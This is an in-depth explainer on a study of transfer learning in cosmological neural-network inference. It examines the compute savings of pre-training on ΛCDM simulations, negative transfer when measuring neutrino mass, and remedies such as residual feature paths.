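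This saving is still useful because an astronomer who allows for massive neutrinos must also re-estimate h and ns, since the old estimates assumed that neutrinos had no mass. Data more sensitive to the new effect might also produce larger gains, or larger losses. But the results give no reason to expect that pre-training on ΛCDM makes it ten times easier to measure neutrino mass or modified gravity.

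### How much pre-training is enough?

Krishnaraj and colleagues say that 2,000 pre-training simulations were enough to help in all their examples and that 22,000 helped more, but they don't quantify the difference. "All" must exclude the local test, where they found no benefit.

Earlier work suggests why both halves of that statement could be true. In *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?*, Bairagi, Wandelt and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025) trained networks to recover the same five ΛCDM parameters from the power spectrum. They compared the networks' precision with the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical limit on how precisely any unbiased method can measure a parameter from given data. The networks fell short of the bound with 1,500 training simulations. They came close with about 4,000, and more simulations hardly helped.

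They made that comparison at one central set of parameter values, however. Averaged over the whole range of simulated universes, the error kept falling well beyond 4,000 simulations. The part of it above the theoretical limit shrank roughly as

N^(−0.36),

where N is the number of training simulations. Multiplying N by 11, from 2,000 to 22,000, would cut that part by a little more than half. (Their error measure adds up the logarithms of the errors on each parameter, so this does not translate directly into the totals above.) Krishnaraj and colleagues also average over the whole range, so one would expect them to see a good start at 2,000 and a slower improvement after that.

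The networks trained from scratch had at most about 1,430 simulations from which to learn six or seven parameters, fewer than the 4,000 Bairagi and colleagues needed for five. The study therefore compares pre-training with a baseline that was always short of data. This is realistic, since simulations of extended models are scarce, but it favours any method that adds training examples. The study doesn't include a network trained on both sets of simulations at once, which would have shown whether the gain comes from the two-stage training or just from using more simulations.

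### Is it also a saving in computing time?

A network with a head start uses fewer new simulations but needs ΛCDM ones as well. Let N be the number of pre-training simulations, Δn the number of new simulations saved for each extension, r the cost of a new simulation relative to a ΛCDM one, and m the number of extensions that share the same pre-training. If someone has to run the pre-training simulations specially, they pay off when

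m × r × Δn > N.

A tenfold reduction would save at most 1,260 simulations in the neutrino set (Δn = 1,260), by cutting the number needed from 1,400 to 140. For prior training on N = 22,000 ΛCDM simulations to save computation overall with a single extension, each new simulation would have to take more than 17 times as much computation as a ΛCDM one. If the tenfold reduction is instead from 500 to 50, the ratio would have to be nearly 50.

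Modified gravity comes closest to this. The f(R) simulations used a program called MG-Gadget, according to Quijote's *Modified Gravity* page. *Euclid preparation. Simulations and nonlinearities beyond ΛCDM. 1. Numerical methods and validation* (2024) includes MG-Gadget in a comparison of such programs for the European space telescope Euclid. It puts a typical ΛCDM run at around 1,000 processor-hours and finds that f(R) runs that solve the full equation for the extra field take about ten times as long. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the runs used different machines and settings. For modified gravity simulations in general, *Fast full N-body simulations of generic modified gravity* (2021) gives a range of two to about ten times the computing time of ΛCDM.

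If an f(R) simulation takes ten times as much computing time as a ΛCDM one, 22,000 ΛCDM simulations take as much as 2,200 f(R) simulations, slightly more than the whole f(R) set of 2,048. Someone starting with no simulations could use that time to double the f(R) set instead. The true ratio may be higher, because only the f(R) simulations in the study follow neutrino particles.

With other extensions, the pre-training would have to be reused more times to recover the compute it took. A run with massive neutrinos follows twice as many particles as a ΛCDM run, so a reasonable guess is that it takes about twice the compute, and the pre-training would have to serve nine such extensions. Non-Gaussian runs take about as much compute as ΛCDM runs, but their training sets have only 700 simulations. A tenfold reduction would save 630 of these, so the pre-training would have to serve 35 such extensions.

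Pre-training on 2,000 simulations is much easier to justify. It would be worthwhile for a single extension at a cost ratio of about 1.6 if the saving were still tenfold, though the saving is presumably smaller with less pre-training.

The ΛCDM simulations already existed. Bairagi and colleagues had produced the set of 32,768 to test their predictions about how many simulations a network needs, and had released it to the public. For Krishnaraj and colleagues, and anyone else who downloads the set, pre-training takes only the time to train a network, which is tiny compared with the time to run the simulations. Bairagi and colleagues trained their network on the smaller Quijote set in about an hour on one graphics processor. One pre-trained network can also serve several extensions, apart from differences in the number of dummy nodes. This fits the aim Bayer described to Gizmodo of finding methods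 that work "without requiring huge new simulation suites for every scenario".

The simulations of the extended models also existed already, so the study itself saved none. Prior training would save simulations when someone wants to test an extension that nobody has simulated yet, but that project would also need simulations for validation. If it used 300 for validation, as the study did, cutting the training simulations from 1,400 to 140 would cut the total from 1,700 to 440, less than a factor of four. A smaller validation set would increase that factor but make it harder to judge when to stop training.

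Approximate simulations can also save computing time. In the Euclid comparison, the MG-COLA program, which approximates both gravity and the extra field, ran ΛCDM simulations in about a tenth of the usual time and took only slightly longer for f(R). Its predictions for how much f(R) gravity boosts the power spectrum stayed within about 3% of those from the full programs. If an error of that size is acceptable, using an approximate program could save more computing time than pre-training does.

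## Why did prior training make neutrino mass harder to measure?

In one test, which used the marked power spectrum and few massive-neutrino simulations, the pre-trained network had larger errors on both σ8 and Mν than a network trained from scratch on the same simulations. Krishnaraj and colleagues attribute this to a degeneracy between the two parameters. They argue that during pre-training the network learned to infer σ8 from features of the data that partly reflect Mν once neutrinos have mass. This explanation is plausible and fits much of what cosmologists know about neutrinos, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than the workshop version of the paper suggests.

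### How large was the loss?

The workshop version describes the loss only as "noticeably worse" and gives no figure, but the axes of its error plots again provide rough limits. With the marked power spectrum, typical errors lie between about 0.19 and 0.26 eV for Mν and between about 0.016 and 0.047 for σ8. Those ranges cover both networks at every n, so pre-training cannot have added much more than 0.08 eV to the typical error on Mν, and it could have tripled the error on σ8 at most. The true losses are probably well below these limits, because the same ranges also include the improvement from increasing the number of simulations from about 50 to 1,400.

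Someone who looked only at the total error would have concluded that pre-training was harmless. According to the main text of the workshop version, the pre-trained network always had the lower total. According to an appendix, pre-training with the marked power spectrum "does not offer a significant advantage at any number of training simulations". Both can be true if the advantage was consistent but small. σ8 barely counts in the total, and gains on other parameters must have made up for the loss on Mν.

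The two rival designs did worse. With the frozen network, even the total error was higher than without pre-training, which fits the explanation. With fewer than 100 neutrino simulations, however, the frozen design was about as good as the others, perhaps because so few examples cannot change the other networks much either. The explanation does not account for why the design without a dummy node did worse than the almost identical one with it.

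Krishnaraj and colleagues used the marked power spectrum only for neutrinos, so the evidence that the dummy-node design is harmful comes from one extension and one summary statistic. Negative transfer is well known in machine learning, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues review about fifty methods for dealing with it in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020).

### Why neutrino mass looks like a change in σ8

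The wavenumber at which neutrinos stop clustering like other matter and start to stream out of clumps is, according to *Constraining Neutrino Mass with the Tomographic Weak Lensing Bispectrum* (2018),

k = 0.0072 × √(Mν / 0.1 eV) × √(Ωm / 0.315) h per megaparsec.

The study's power spectra begin at 0.0089, so if Mν is 0.1 eV, the whole curve lies on the small-scale side of the transition. Even at 1 eV, the transition is at 0.023, and only the first three of the 79 bins, which are the noisiest, lie on the large-scale side. The loss of power sets in gradually, so the curve does change shape, but most of the change a network can detect is an overall drop in power, which a smaller σ8 also produces.

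Adrian Bayer, who co-wrote the 2026 study, had earlier worked out with Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues how much this resemblance limits a measurement. Their 2021 paper, *Detecting Neutrino Mass by Combining Matter Clustering, Halos, and Voids*, used Quijote simulations and the same kind of power spectrum. They did a Fisher analysis, which compares how strongly each bin responds to each parameter with how much the bin varies by chance. This gives the Cramér–Rao lower bound on each parameter's error. For Mν, the bound was 0.77 eV when the other five parameters were also unknown, which is most of the range that the 2026 study's simulations cover.

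A count of voids by size is an even worse guide to neutrino mass on its own, with an error of 1.1 eV, but combining it with the power spectrum brings the error down to 0.025 eV. The two work well together because each constrains a different combination of Mν and σ8 (and of the other parameters), much as two crossing lines fix a point on a map. Adding a count of halos, the dense clumps in which galaxies form, lowers the error on neutrino mass to 0.018 eV. With all three measurements, the error on σ8 is 0.0015, compared with 0.014 from the power spectrum alone.

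Voids help because σ8 and neutrino mass affect them differently. *Massive Neutrinos Leave Fingerprints on Cosmic Voids* (2018) cites earlier simulations in which no change in σ8 could reproduce neutrinos' effects on the number of voids, their density profiles and the motion of matter around them. The marked power spectrum gives voids extra weight, so researchers can use it to exploit the same difference without identifying individual voids.

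### Why the more informative summary suffered

In *Using the Marked Power Spectrum to Detect the Signature of Neutrinos*, Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2020) did the same kind of Fisher analysis of both summaries for a simulated box the same size as the study's.

| Summary of all the matter | Smallest possible error on σ8 | Smallest possible error on Mν |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power spectrum | 0.013 | 0.83 eV |
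| Marked power spectrum | 0.0019 | 0.017 eV |

For Mν, the table explains the contrast fairly well. Even an ideal method could hardly distinguish a light neutrino from a heavy one using the ordinary power spectrum, so every network's estimate ends up near the middle of the range and a bad starting point does no harm. The marked power spectrum does contain information about Mν, so the starting point can affect the result.

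The study's networks extracted only a little of that information. Their lowest typical error, about 0.19 eV, is eleven times the theoretical minimum. Part of the gap is expected, because the minimum applies only to one central set of parameter values. The minimum may also be too optimistic. In *Beware of Fake νs*, Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak (2021) question how reliable Fisher forecasts are for summaries beyond the power spectrum, and recommend testing the forecasts on simulations not used to make them.

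The loss on σ8 needs a further explanation, because the networks measured σ8 well with both summaries. An experiment in *Beware of Fake νs* suggests one. Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak simulated a universe with Mν = 0.15 eV and a "fake" one with massless neutrinos, both starting with ripples in the same places. They adjusted the strength of the fake universe's ripples at each wavelength so that, in the simplified theory of gravity that defines σ8, the two universes would have the same power spectrum today. The universes therefore had the same σ8 but different neutrino masses.

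The ordinary power spectra of all the matter then agreed to within about 1%, but the marked power spectra differed on all scales. In this comparison, a rule for inferring σ8 from the ordinary power spectrum would still work when neutrinos gain mass, while a rule based on the marked one would start to give wrong values. Krishnaraj and colleagues found this pattern, although most of their simulated neutrinos are heavier than 0.15 eV.

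The same experiment suggests that the problem would be different with real data, because astronomers cannot map all the matter in three dimensions. Galaxies trace the cold matter, and for cold matter the fake universe was almost indistinguishable from the one with massive neutrinos, even in the marked power spectrum. Gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter, does respond to neutrinos, but their effect is mixed with that of Ωm and averaged along the line of sight. In lensing, too, the fake universe closely matched the one with massive neutrinos except on large scales. Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) analysed simulated galaxies in *Cosmological Information in the Marked Power Spectrum of the Galaxy Field* and found that a marked power spectrum reduced the error on Mν by only 15–25% compared with the ordinary one, though it halved the error on σ8.

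Krishnaraj and colleagues expect transfer to be easier with galaxies or lensing, partly because there is less to learn about neutrino mass from them.

### A toy example

Two made-up measurements are enough to show how a good rule becomes a bad one. Let s be the strength of clumping and m the neutrino mass, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a precise small-scale measurement x₁ and a noisier large-scale one x₂ follow

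x₁ = s − 0.5m

x₂ = s + noise.

In pre-training the neutrino mass m is always 0, so both measurements equal the clumping strength s, apart from the noise in x₂. The best rule is therefore to ignore x₂ and take s = x₁. In a universe with s = 0.80 and m = 0.20, the small-scale measurement is x₁ = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The pre-trained rule then gives s = 0.70, so the effect of neutrino mass is misread as weaker clumping.

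The correct rule, leaving the noise aside, is

s = x₂ and m = 2(x₂ − x₁).

With x₂ = 0.80, this gives s = 0.80 and m = 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. To learn this solution, training has to move the weight for s from the precise measurement, x₁, to the noisy one, x₂. The pre-training data contained no sign of this, since x₂ was only a noisier copy of x₁ there.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the error with a simpler correction. If m is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5, so x₁ is too low by 0.25 on average. The old rule has a mean squared error of 0.083, no better than always guessing the mean. Adding a constant 0.25 to its output cuts the error to 0.021 without changing the weight on either measurement. The remaining error comes from the variation in m between universes, and only shifting weight towards x₂ can remove it. Small learning rates and a rule that stops training when progress stalls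 both make it more likely that training ends with only the partial correction.

### When there are too few examples to settle the rule

In the toy problem, fine-tuning would find the correct rule from any starting point if it had enough varied examples, but the starting point matters when examples are scarce. Even the simplest rule, a weighted sum of the 79 bins, has 79 weights for each parameter. Fifty simulated universes cannot determine 79 weights, so many different rules fit all fifty perfectly, and the weights are called *not identifiable*. The study's networks have far more weights, so the ambiguity is greater.

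An extreme version of the toy has a single training example, the universe with s = 0.80, x₁ = 0.70 and x₂ = 0.80. Any pair of weights that satisfies

0.70w₁ + 0.80w₂ = 0.80

gives the right answer for it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input and stops when the error is gone. For a weighted sum, it ends at the fitting rule closest to where it began. The table follows two starting points and then applies the resulting rules to a new universe with s = 0.60 and m = 0.60, where x₁ = 0.30 and x₂ = 0.60.

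| Rule | Weights on x₁ and x₂ before training | After training | Estimate of s in the new universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 and 0 | 1.06 and 0.07 | 0.36 |
| From scratch | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Correct | – | 0 and 1 | 0.60 |

Both trained rules fit their one example exactly but are wrong about the new universe, and the pre-trained rule's error is twice as large. Its weight on x₁ should have dropped to zero but rose instead, because x₁ was too low and increasing its weight was part of the quickest way to raise the answer.

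The same holds for any number of weights. Let w* be the correct weights and w₀ the weights at the start. Training corrects the part of the gap w* − w₀ that the examples reveal and leaves the rest as it was. A network that starts from zero keeps an error equal to the hidden part of w*. A pre-trained network keeps the hidden part of w* − w₀. Pre-training therefore helps if, in the directions that the examples leave open, the old weights are closer to the correct ones than zero is. It hurts if they are further away. (This leaves out noise, and real networks start from small random weights.)

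*Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) works out a related case in full. It shows that when the new task has more weights than examples, poor pre-trained models can make the result worse than the smallest weights that fit the examples, which training produces when all weights start at zero. This effect, called negative transfer, appears in the paper when the earlier task had about as many weights as examples. Fitted weights are known to be erratic in that condition, so the pre-trained models are poor even at their own task. The network in the cosmology study, by contrast, was good at its old task and ran into trouble because the task changed.

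*Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* (Kobayashi, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It analyses a method that fits old and new data together and splits each weight into a shared part and a part specific to each dataset. When the new data cannot determine all the weights, the old data can fill the gap, but they can also amplify the error. Kobayashi derives the condition under which that happens and confirms the mechanism on synthetic data.

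The condition depends on the true weights for the new task, which nobody knows. Kobayashi therefore derives a substitute that an analyst can check from the data after assuming an upper limit on how much the old and new weights differ. An engineer working on an industrial process, the paper's field, may have a good idea of that limit, but a physicist looking for an unknown effect usually doesn't. Both papers are about linear regression, so they show that negative transfer can arise in this way, but not that it did in the study's networks.

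The ambiguity about weights is separate from the degeneracy between σ8 and Mν, though each makes the other worse. More simulations remove the ambiguity about which rule is correct, but two different universes can still have nearly the same power spectrum. When two parameters have similar effects, the correct rule depends on small differences between bins, which a few dozen noisy examples show poorly. Old weights are most likely to persist in this case.

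### Which parts of the data did the network use?

To test their explanation, Krishnaraj and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. It is based on the Shapley value, a way to share a team's winnings fairly in game theory. The method starts with the average output over many universes, then reveals the inputs for one universe one at a time and records how much the output changes with each. The size of each change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so an input's SHAP value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The SHAP values for one universe add up to the difference between the network's output for that universe and the average.

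For a weighted sum of independent inputs this reduces to

SHAP value of input i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

In the toy example, the pre-trained rule is s = x₁. If the average of x₁ is 0.50, a universe with x₁ = 0.70 gets a SHAP value of +0.20 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A positive value means that the input raised the estimate for that universe. If high values of an input go with positive SHAP values, increasing that input raises the estimate.

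Krishnaraj and colleagues applied this to two networks that use the marked power spectrum. One had only been pre-trained, on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations. The other had then been fine-tuned on 50 massive-neutrino simulations, where the loss of accuracy is greatest. They report these changes:

| Estimate | Pre-trained network | After fine-tuning on 50 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| σ8 | More small-scale power raises it | More small-scale power lowers it; large scales matter more |
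| Mν | Not trained | More small-scale power raises it |
| Ωm | Uses both small and large scales | Small scales matter less; large-scale pattern much the same |

The researchers conclude that the network lost accuracy because it had to "unlearn" its rule for inferring σ8 from small scales, attribute the signal at those scales to a mixture of Mν and σ8, and relearn σ8 from other information.

The move towards large scales makes physical sense. *What does the Marked Power Spectrum Measure?* (Philcox, Massara and Spergel, 2020) shows that weighting by local density carries information about small-scale structure into the large-scale part of the marked power spectrum. A network that can no longer rely on small scales for σ8 would therefore have some of the same information available at large scales.

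But the analysis lacks a control because it doesn't include SHAP values for a network trained from scratch on the same 50 simulations. Any network trained to measure both σ8 and Mν should use small scales differently from one trained only on simulations without massive neutrinos. The from-scratch network might show the same pattern and still be more accurate, in which case the pattern would reflect the new task and wouldn't explain why pre-training hurt.

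Krishnaraj and colleagues could have tested this explanation further with material they already had. If a well-learned σ8 rule is the obstacle, more pre-training might reduce accuracy further. They plot errors for several amounts of pre-training but do not discuss whether the loss of accuracy grows with the amount. They could also have computed SHAP values for networks fine-tuned on 1,400 simulations, to see how much those networks rely on each input when data are plentiful.

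SHAP values also need some caution here because neighbouring bins rise and fall together. A network can weight them in many ways, even with opposite signs, and give almost the same estimates. With only 50 examples, retraining might produce different SHAP values.

### Do the reported signs fit the physics?

The signs in the fine-tuned network are puzzling. Krishnaraj and colleagues note that massive neutrinos suppress small-scale power. More small-scale power should therefore indicate lighter neutrinos, but it raises the network's estimate of Mν. The toy model also differs from the network. Its correct rule, m = 2(x₂ − x₁), puts a negative weight on the small-scale measurement, and its rule for s gives that measurement no weight.

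Incomplete unlearning doesn't seem to explain the reversal for σ8 either. In the toy model, a network that had kept too much of its old rule would still raise its estimate of s when small-scale power increased.

One possible answer is that the marked power spectrum responds differently from the ordinary one. In the simplest approximation given by Philcox and colleagues, it equals the ordinary power spectrum multiplied by

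[1 − C₁W(k)]² / m̄², with C₁ = p / (1 + δs).

W falls from 1 on the largest scales to about 0 on small ones, and m̄ is the average weight. Krishnaraj and colleagues do not state the settings of their mark. With the settings that Massara and colleagues found best for neutrinos (p = 2 and δs = 0.25), C₁ is 1.6. The bracket squared is then 0.36 on the largest scales and 1 on small scales, so the marked power spectrum should behave much like the ordinary one on small scales, which gives no reason for a reversal. This is weak evidence, however, because Philcox and colleagues warn that their theory breaks down for the present-day universe if the mark averages density over short distances.

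A better answer may lie in what stays fixed when neutrino mass changes. When cosmologists say that neutrinos suppress small-scale power, they are usually comparing universes that began with equally strong ripples. *The CMB neutrino mass / vacuum energy degeneracy* (2018) stresses that the effect on the power spectrum depends substantially on which other parameters are held fixed. Quijote fixes today's σ8, so a universe with heavier neutrinos must start with stronger ripples to reach the same σ8. Those stronger ripples make up for most of the power that the neutrinos remove on the scales σ8 measures. If s stands for σ8, the toy's equation x₁ = s − 0.5m does not describe this situation.

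The reported signs would be correct if, at a given σ8, heavier neutrinos *raised* the marked power, and did so more on small scales than on large ones. For example, suppose

x₁ = s + 0.5m and x₂ = s + 0.25m.

The correct rule is then m = 4(x₁ − x₂) and s = 2x₂ − x₁. A higher x₁ raises the estimate of m and lowers the estimate of s, as in the fine-tuned network.

Anyone can check this with the public Quijote simulations, which include 500 runs at each of three neutrino masses, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 eV, all with σ8 = 0.834, and 500 runs with massless neutrinos that started the same way. If marked power rises with neutrino mass in these runs, the general explanation can still hold, but the confusion works in the opposite direction from the toy example: under the pre-trained rule, massive neutrinos would look like a higher σ8. If marked power falls, the SHAP signs contradict the explanation they are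 supposed to support.

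## What does "unlearning" old physics mean, and can negative transfer be prevented?

Krishnaraj and colleagues use "unlearning" to describe a change that ordinary fine-tuning has to make to the network's rule for σ8. That rule relied on small-scale power in a way that stops working once neutrinos have mass. The researchers neither propose nor test a separate unlearning procedure. The press release for the journal version used the word in its headline, as something AI "may need" to do, which makes it sound like an extra step.

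The old rule was not a mistake. The network's best guess for σ8 is an average over the universes that could have produced its data, and in pre-training none of them had massive neutrinos. If x is the marked power spectrum, the correct estimates in the two stages are:

pre-training: the average σ8 given x, with Mν = 0

fine-tuning: the average σ8 given x, over every Mν that fits x.

The first estimate is still correct for a universe with massless neutrinos. Fine-tuning has to remove an assumption that held in every pre-training example, but most of the old physics, such as how gravity gathers matter, stays true.

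Computer scientists use similar terms for two other problems. In machine unlearning, engineers try to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model, such as someone's private records, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. In catastrophic forgetting, a network accidentally loses an old skill while training on a new task. The neutrino network has nearly the opposite problem, because it keeps too much of its old rule. Further training may also make it worse at measuring σ8 in universes with massless neutrinos, though Krishnaraj and colleagues do not report testing this. Anyone who needs the old skill can keep a copy of the pre-trained network.

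### Which design did best?

The dummy-node design did best of the three, and the design that adds a new random output for fine-tuning came second. The frozen network with a new head came last, except with fewer than 100 neutrino simulations, when it did about as well as the others. Krishnaraj and colleagues report this comparison only for massive neutrinos.

The workshop version's abstract confusingly credits "bottleneck structures" with the best performance. A bottleneck is normally a narrow layer that forces a network to compress its data, but the dummy node is an extra output. The design with a real bottleneck, a layer of 10 neurons, performed worst.

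The toy example from the previous section shows why a frozen network can fail. It had a precise small-scale measurement, x₁ = s − 0.5m, and a noisier large-scale one, x₂ = s + noise, where s is the strength of clumping and m is the neutrino mass. If pre-training kept only x₁, which was all the network needed while m was 0, then a universe with s = 0.80 and m = 0.20 produces the same feature, 0.70, as a universe with s = 0.70 and massless neutrinos. The large-scale measurement would distinguish them, at about 0.80 against 0.70, but the head never receives it, so it must give the same answer for both however many examples it trains on. If s and m vary evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight-line rule based on x₁ alone has a mean squared error of 0.017 for s and 0.067 for m, compared with 0.083 for always guessing the mean.

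The real frozen network passes on ten numbers, but only five are needed to describe five parameters, so some information about neutrinos may get through by accident. Having only ten numbers could also help when simulations are scarce, because 50 examples can determine the 10 weights in a weighted sum of 10 features but not the 79 weights in a sum over all the bins. This may be why the frozen design kept up with the others below 100 simulations and fell behind above that.

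Freezing did less damage in a study where both stages of training covered the same parameters. In *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference*, Saoulis, Lin and colleagues (2026) pre-trained networks on quick, approximate simulations of gravitational lensing and fine-tuned them on detailed ones. Freezing the features worked less well than full fine-tuning when there were few detailed simulations, but nearly as well with 530. This is the reverse of the neutrino result, where extra examples could not restore information that the frozen layers had discarded. The frozen lensing features already held most of the information about every parameter, so the rest of the network only needed enough examples to learn to use it.

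### Why did the dummy node help only partly?

The dummy-node design can beat the frozen one because fine-tuning changes all its layers. Its lead over the design with a new random output is harder to explain. One possibility is that weight decay shrank the dummy's weights during pre-training. In fine-tuning, the correction that the sixth output sends back to the hidden layers is proportional to

(ŷ₆ − y₆) × w₆,

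where ŷ₆ − y₆ is the error on neutrino mass and w₆ stands for the weights that connect the last hidden layer to that output. If w₆ is close to zero, the hidden layers barely change at first, and the output starts by learning to use the features already there. If w₆ is random, arbitrary corrections reach the hidden layers from the first batch and disturb the features on which σ8 depends. Krishnaraj and colleagues do not report the size of these weights, so this is a guess. Luck in tuning could also account for the difference.

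Neither design removes the cause of the harm, because an unscored output does not stop the network from learning the same rule for σ8.

Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators*, use dummy parameters differently. Their network estimates a full posterior, which during pre-training includes parameters that the simple simulator lacks. Since the data contain no information about these parameters, the network correctly learns to return their prior. The equivalent in the cosmology study would be to train the sixth output to predict random neutrino masses during pre-training, so that it learned to output 0.5 for every universe. Fine-tuning would then start from a sensible guess for Mν, but still from the wrong rule for σ8.

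The method worked fairly well in their tests. In one, they pre-trained on a model with two parameters and fine-tuned on a model of a drifting particle with up to four. Accuracy fell as they added parameters but stayed above that of training from scratch. In another, the detailed simulator was a network of 5,120 model neurons with 24 parameters, and the simple version had only 12 of them. Pre-training helped there too, but it helped less when more parameters were missing. Most of their scores cover all the parameters jointly, so a loss of accuracy on one parameter could go unnoticed, as it would in the total error of the cosmology study.

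To test what makes pre-training useful, Krouglova and colleagues also reversed the order of the simple simulator's outputs, so that the first number became the last. This destroys no information, yet pre-training on the reversed data helped much less. The old and new data therefore need to contain the same information in the same form. Massive neutrinos cause a related problem because they change the σ8 implied by a given amount of small-scale power.

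### Giving the network a second path

Krishnaraj and colleagues tried three of the possible remedies on the neutrino problem: the dummy node, more fine-tuning simulations, and a comparison with training from scratch for each parameter. Nobody appears to have tested the other remedies on this problem yet, although several would need no new simulations.

One of the untested remedies comes with a mathematical guarantee. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, keep the pre-trained features frozen but add a new, trainable network beside them that receives the original data. In the version they analyse, the output is

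g(x) = v·f(x) + u h(x),

where f(x) is the list of frozen features, h(x) is the new network's output, and training sets the weights v and u. If the old features are useless, v can go to zero, and what remains is a network trained from scratch. If they are useful, h only has to learn what they miss. This amounts to the worst of the three cosmology designs with a bypass added. In the toy example, x₂ could reach the output through h even though the frozen layers had dropped it.

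The guarantee concerns how fast the error falls as examples accumulate. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error above the unavoidable minimum is at most

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n,

where n is the number of new examples, d the number of inputs, p the number of frozen features and β a measure of how smooth the correct rule is. The first term is the best rate that any method can guarantee when it trains from scratch. For a fixed number of old features, adding them therefore does not slow learning in the long run.

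This result gives little reassurance with 50 neutrino simulations. For 79 inputs and β of about 2, the exponent in the first term is −0.05, so ten times more simulations would lower that term by only about 10%. Real power spectra vary in far fewer than 79 independent ways, and networks learn from them much faster than this worst case, so the formula gives no useful limit on the error at small n, where the harm occurred. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the examples.

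In the toy example, the second path reduces negative transfer but does not prevent it. The single training universe from the previous section has x₁ = 0.70, x₂ = 0.80 and s = 0.80. Suppose the frozen feature is x₁, h is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and all the weights start at zero. Training raises the weights until the answer is right. Because x₁ reaches the output by two routes, its total weight ends up at 0.69, compared with 0.40 for x₂. In the new universe, where the true s is 0.60, the estimate is 0.44, which is better than the 0.36 from ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the 0.49 from training from scratch. Negative transfer remains because one example cannot show that the old feature is misleading.

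Xu and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and tested it on images, text and tables of data. They report that it consistently protected performance when the new data differed from the old or had unreliable labels. In the test most similar to the neutrino problem, they adapted a model pre-trained on single cells to identify regions of a lymph node, using the cells' positions, which the original model had never received. As with neutrino mass, the old features could not contain what the new task needed. But the test did not involve a new effect that imitates an old one.

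Cosmologists have used a similar idea to improve on the power spectrum. Makinen, Heavens and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid summary statistics*, keep the power spectrum of a lensing map and train a small network to extract only what it leaves out. They score the network by Fisher information, which sets the Cramér–Rao bound on each parameter's error:

total information = information in the power spectrum + a term that is never negative.

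By this measure, the combination cannot do worse than the power spectrum alone. The second term is largest when the new summary shares the old one's random errors but responds differently to the parameters. An analyst needs such a summary to separate two parameters with similar effects. In their simulations, the combination contained three to eight times as much information about two parameters as the power spectrum did. An eightfold gain shrinks the joint error region to about a third of its area. Their largest network has only 6,904 adjustable numbers, though they used 4,500 simulations to train and validate it.

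Saoulis and colleagues adopted this scheme for lensing maps. They trained one network on the power spectrum, froze it, and then trained another on the maps to add what was missing. Without the first stage, their measure of precision for Ωm and σ8 fell from 25 to 6. This shows that adding a second network to a frozen one can work well in cosmology, but both networks trained on the same parameters, so the result does not test whether the method prevents negative transfer. For neutrinos, the old summary could be the pre-trained network's estimate of σ8, and the new network would learn whatever separates σ8 from Mν.

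### Including the new effect in pre-training

If neutrino mass varied during pre-training, the network would never learn a rule that works only for massless neutrinos. This would require many simulations with massive neutrinos, which transfer learning is supposed to avoid, but these could be quick, approximate simulations.

The lensing study by Saoulis and colleagues gives some evidence for this approach. Its approximate simulations varied seven cosmological parameters, including neutrino mass and the dark energy parameter w. Lensing maps made from galaxies at several distances can reveal w, which a single snapshot cannot. After fine-tuning on 530 detailed simulations, the pre-trained network's uncertainty on w was 20% smaller than the spread of values allowed at the start, compared with 5% smaller for a network trained only on the detailed simulations. Saoulis and colleagues attribute the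 gain to the approximate simulations' power spectrum formula, which already described the effect of w.

Neither network learned anything about neutrino mass, so varying a parameter in pre-training does not help if the data contain almost no information about it. Another parameter in the same study, which describes how the natural alignment of galaxies depends on the mass of their halos, may have suffered slight negative transfer even though it varied in both stages. The pre-trained network reduced the uncertainty on it by 6%, compared with 10% for the network trained only on detailed simulations. Saoulis and colleagues speculate that the network learned the wrong relationship from the approximate simulations, which do not form realistic halos. An approximate simulation of massive neutrinos would have to model their effect on the marked power spectrum correctly, or the network would have to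 unlearn a different wrong rule.

With this remedy, pre-training no longer relies on ΛCDM alone, which was part of the original goal. Including massive neutrinos in pre-training also doesn't prepare a network for extensions that researchers did not anticipate.

Widening the ranges of the familiar parameters would not prevent the negative transfer seen here, which came from keeping Mν fixed at zero. More variation in Ωm or σ8 would not teach a network the effects of neutrino mass. *Don't Cut Corners* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) does show that networks make larger errors near the edges of their training ranges, and that adding some simulations beyond those edges helps. This matters more as the number of parameters grows. With the neutrino set's seven parameters, about half of all evenly spread simulations lie within 5% of the edge of at least one range.

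Tirapongprasert and Ho's method could improve fine-tuning, though they did not test pre-trained networks. It could help at only one end of the range for Mν, which runs to 1 eV. Realistic values, around 0.1 eV or less, lie near the lower edge, and a standard simulation cannot give neutrinos a negative mass.

### Choosing data that separate the parameters

A better data summary, such as one that adds voids and halos to the power spectrum, could reduce the degeneracy between σ8 and Mν, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent negative transfer. The marked power spectrum separates the two parameters better than the ordinary power spectrum does, yet it was the summary that showed negative transfer.

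What matters for transfer is how far the pre-trained rule goes wrong when the new effect appears. In the toy example, let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical noise in x₁ and x₂. While m is 0, the best combination of the two gives x₁ a weight of

w₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

and a neutrino mass m later shifts the estimate of s by −0.5m × w₁. If x₂ is five times noisier than x₁, then w₁ is 0.96, and nearly the whole effect of the neutrinos ends up in the estimate. If the two are equally precise, w₁ is 0.5, and the shift is half as large. The most useful addition would therefore be a precise measurement of σ8 that neutrinos barely affect. A robust but noisy measurement would not help much, since pre-training would give it little weight.

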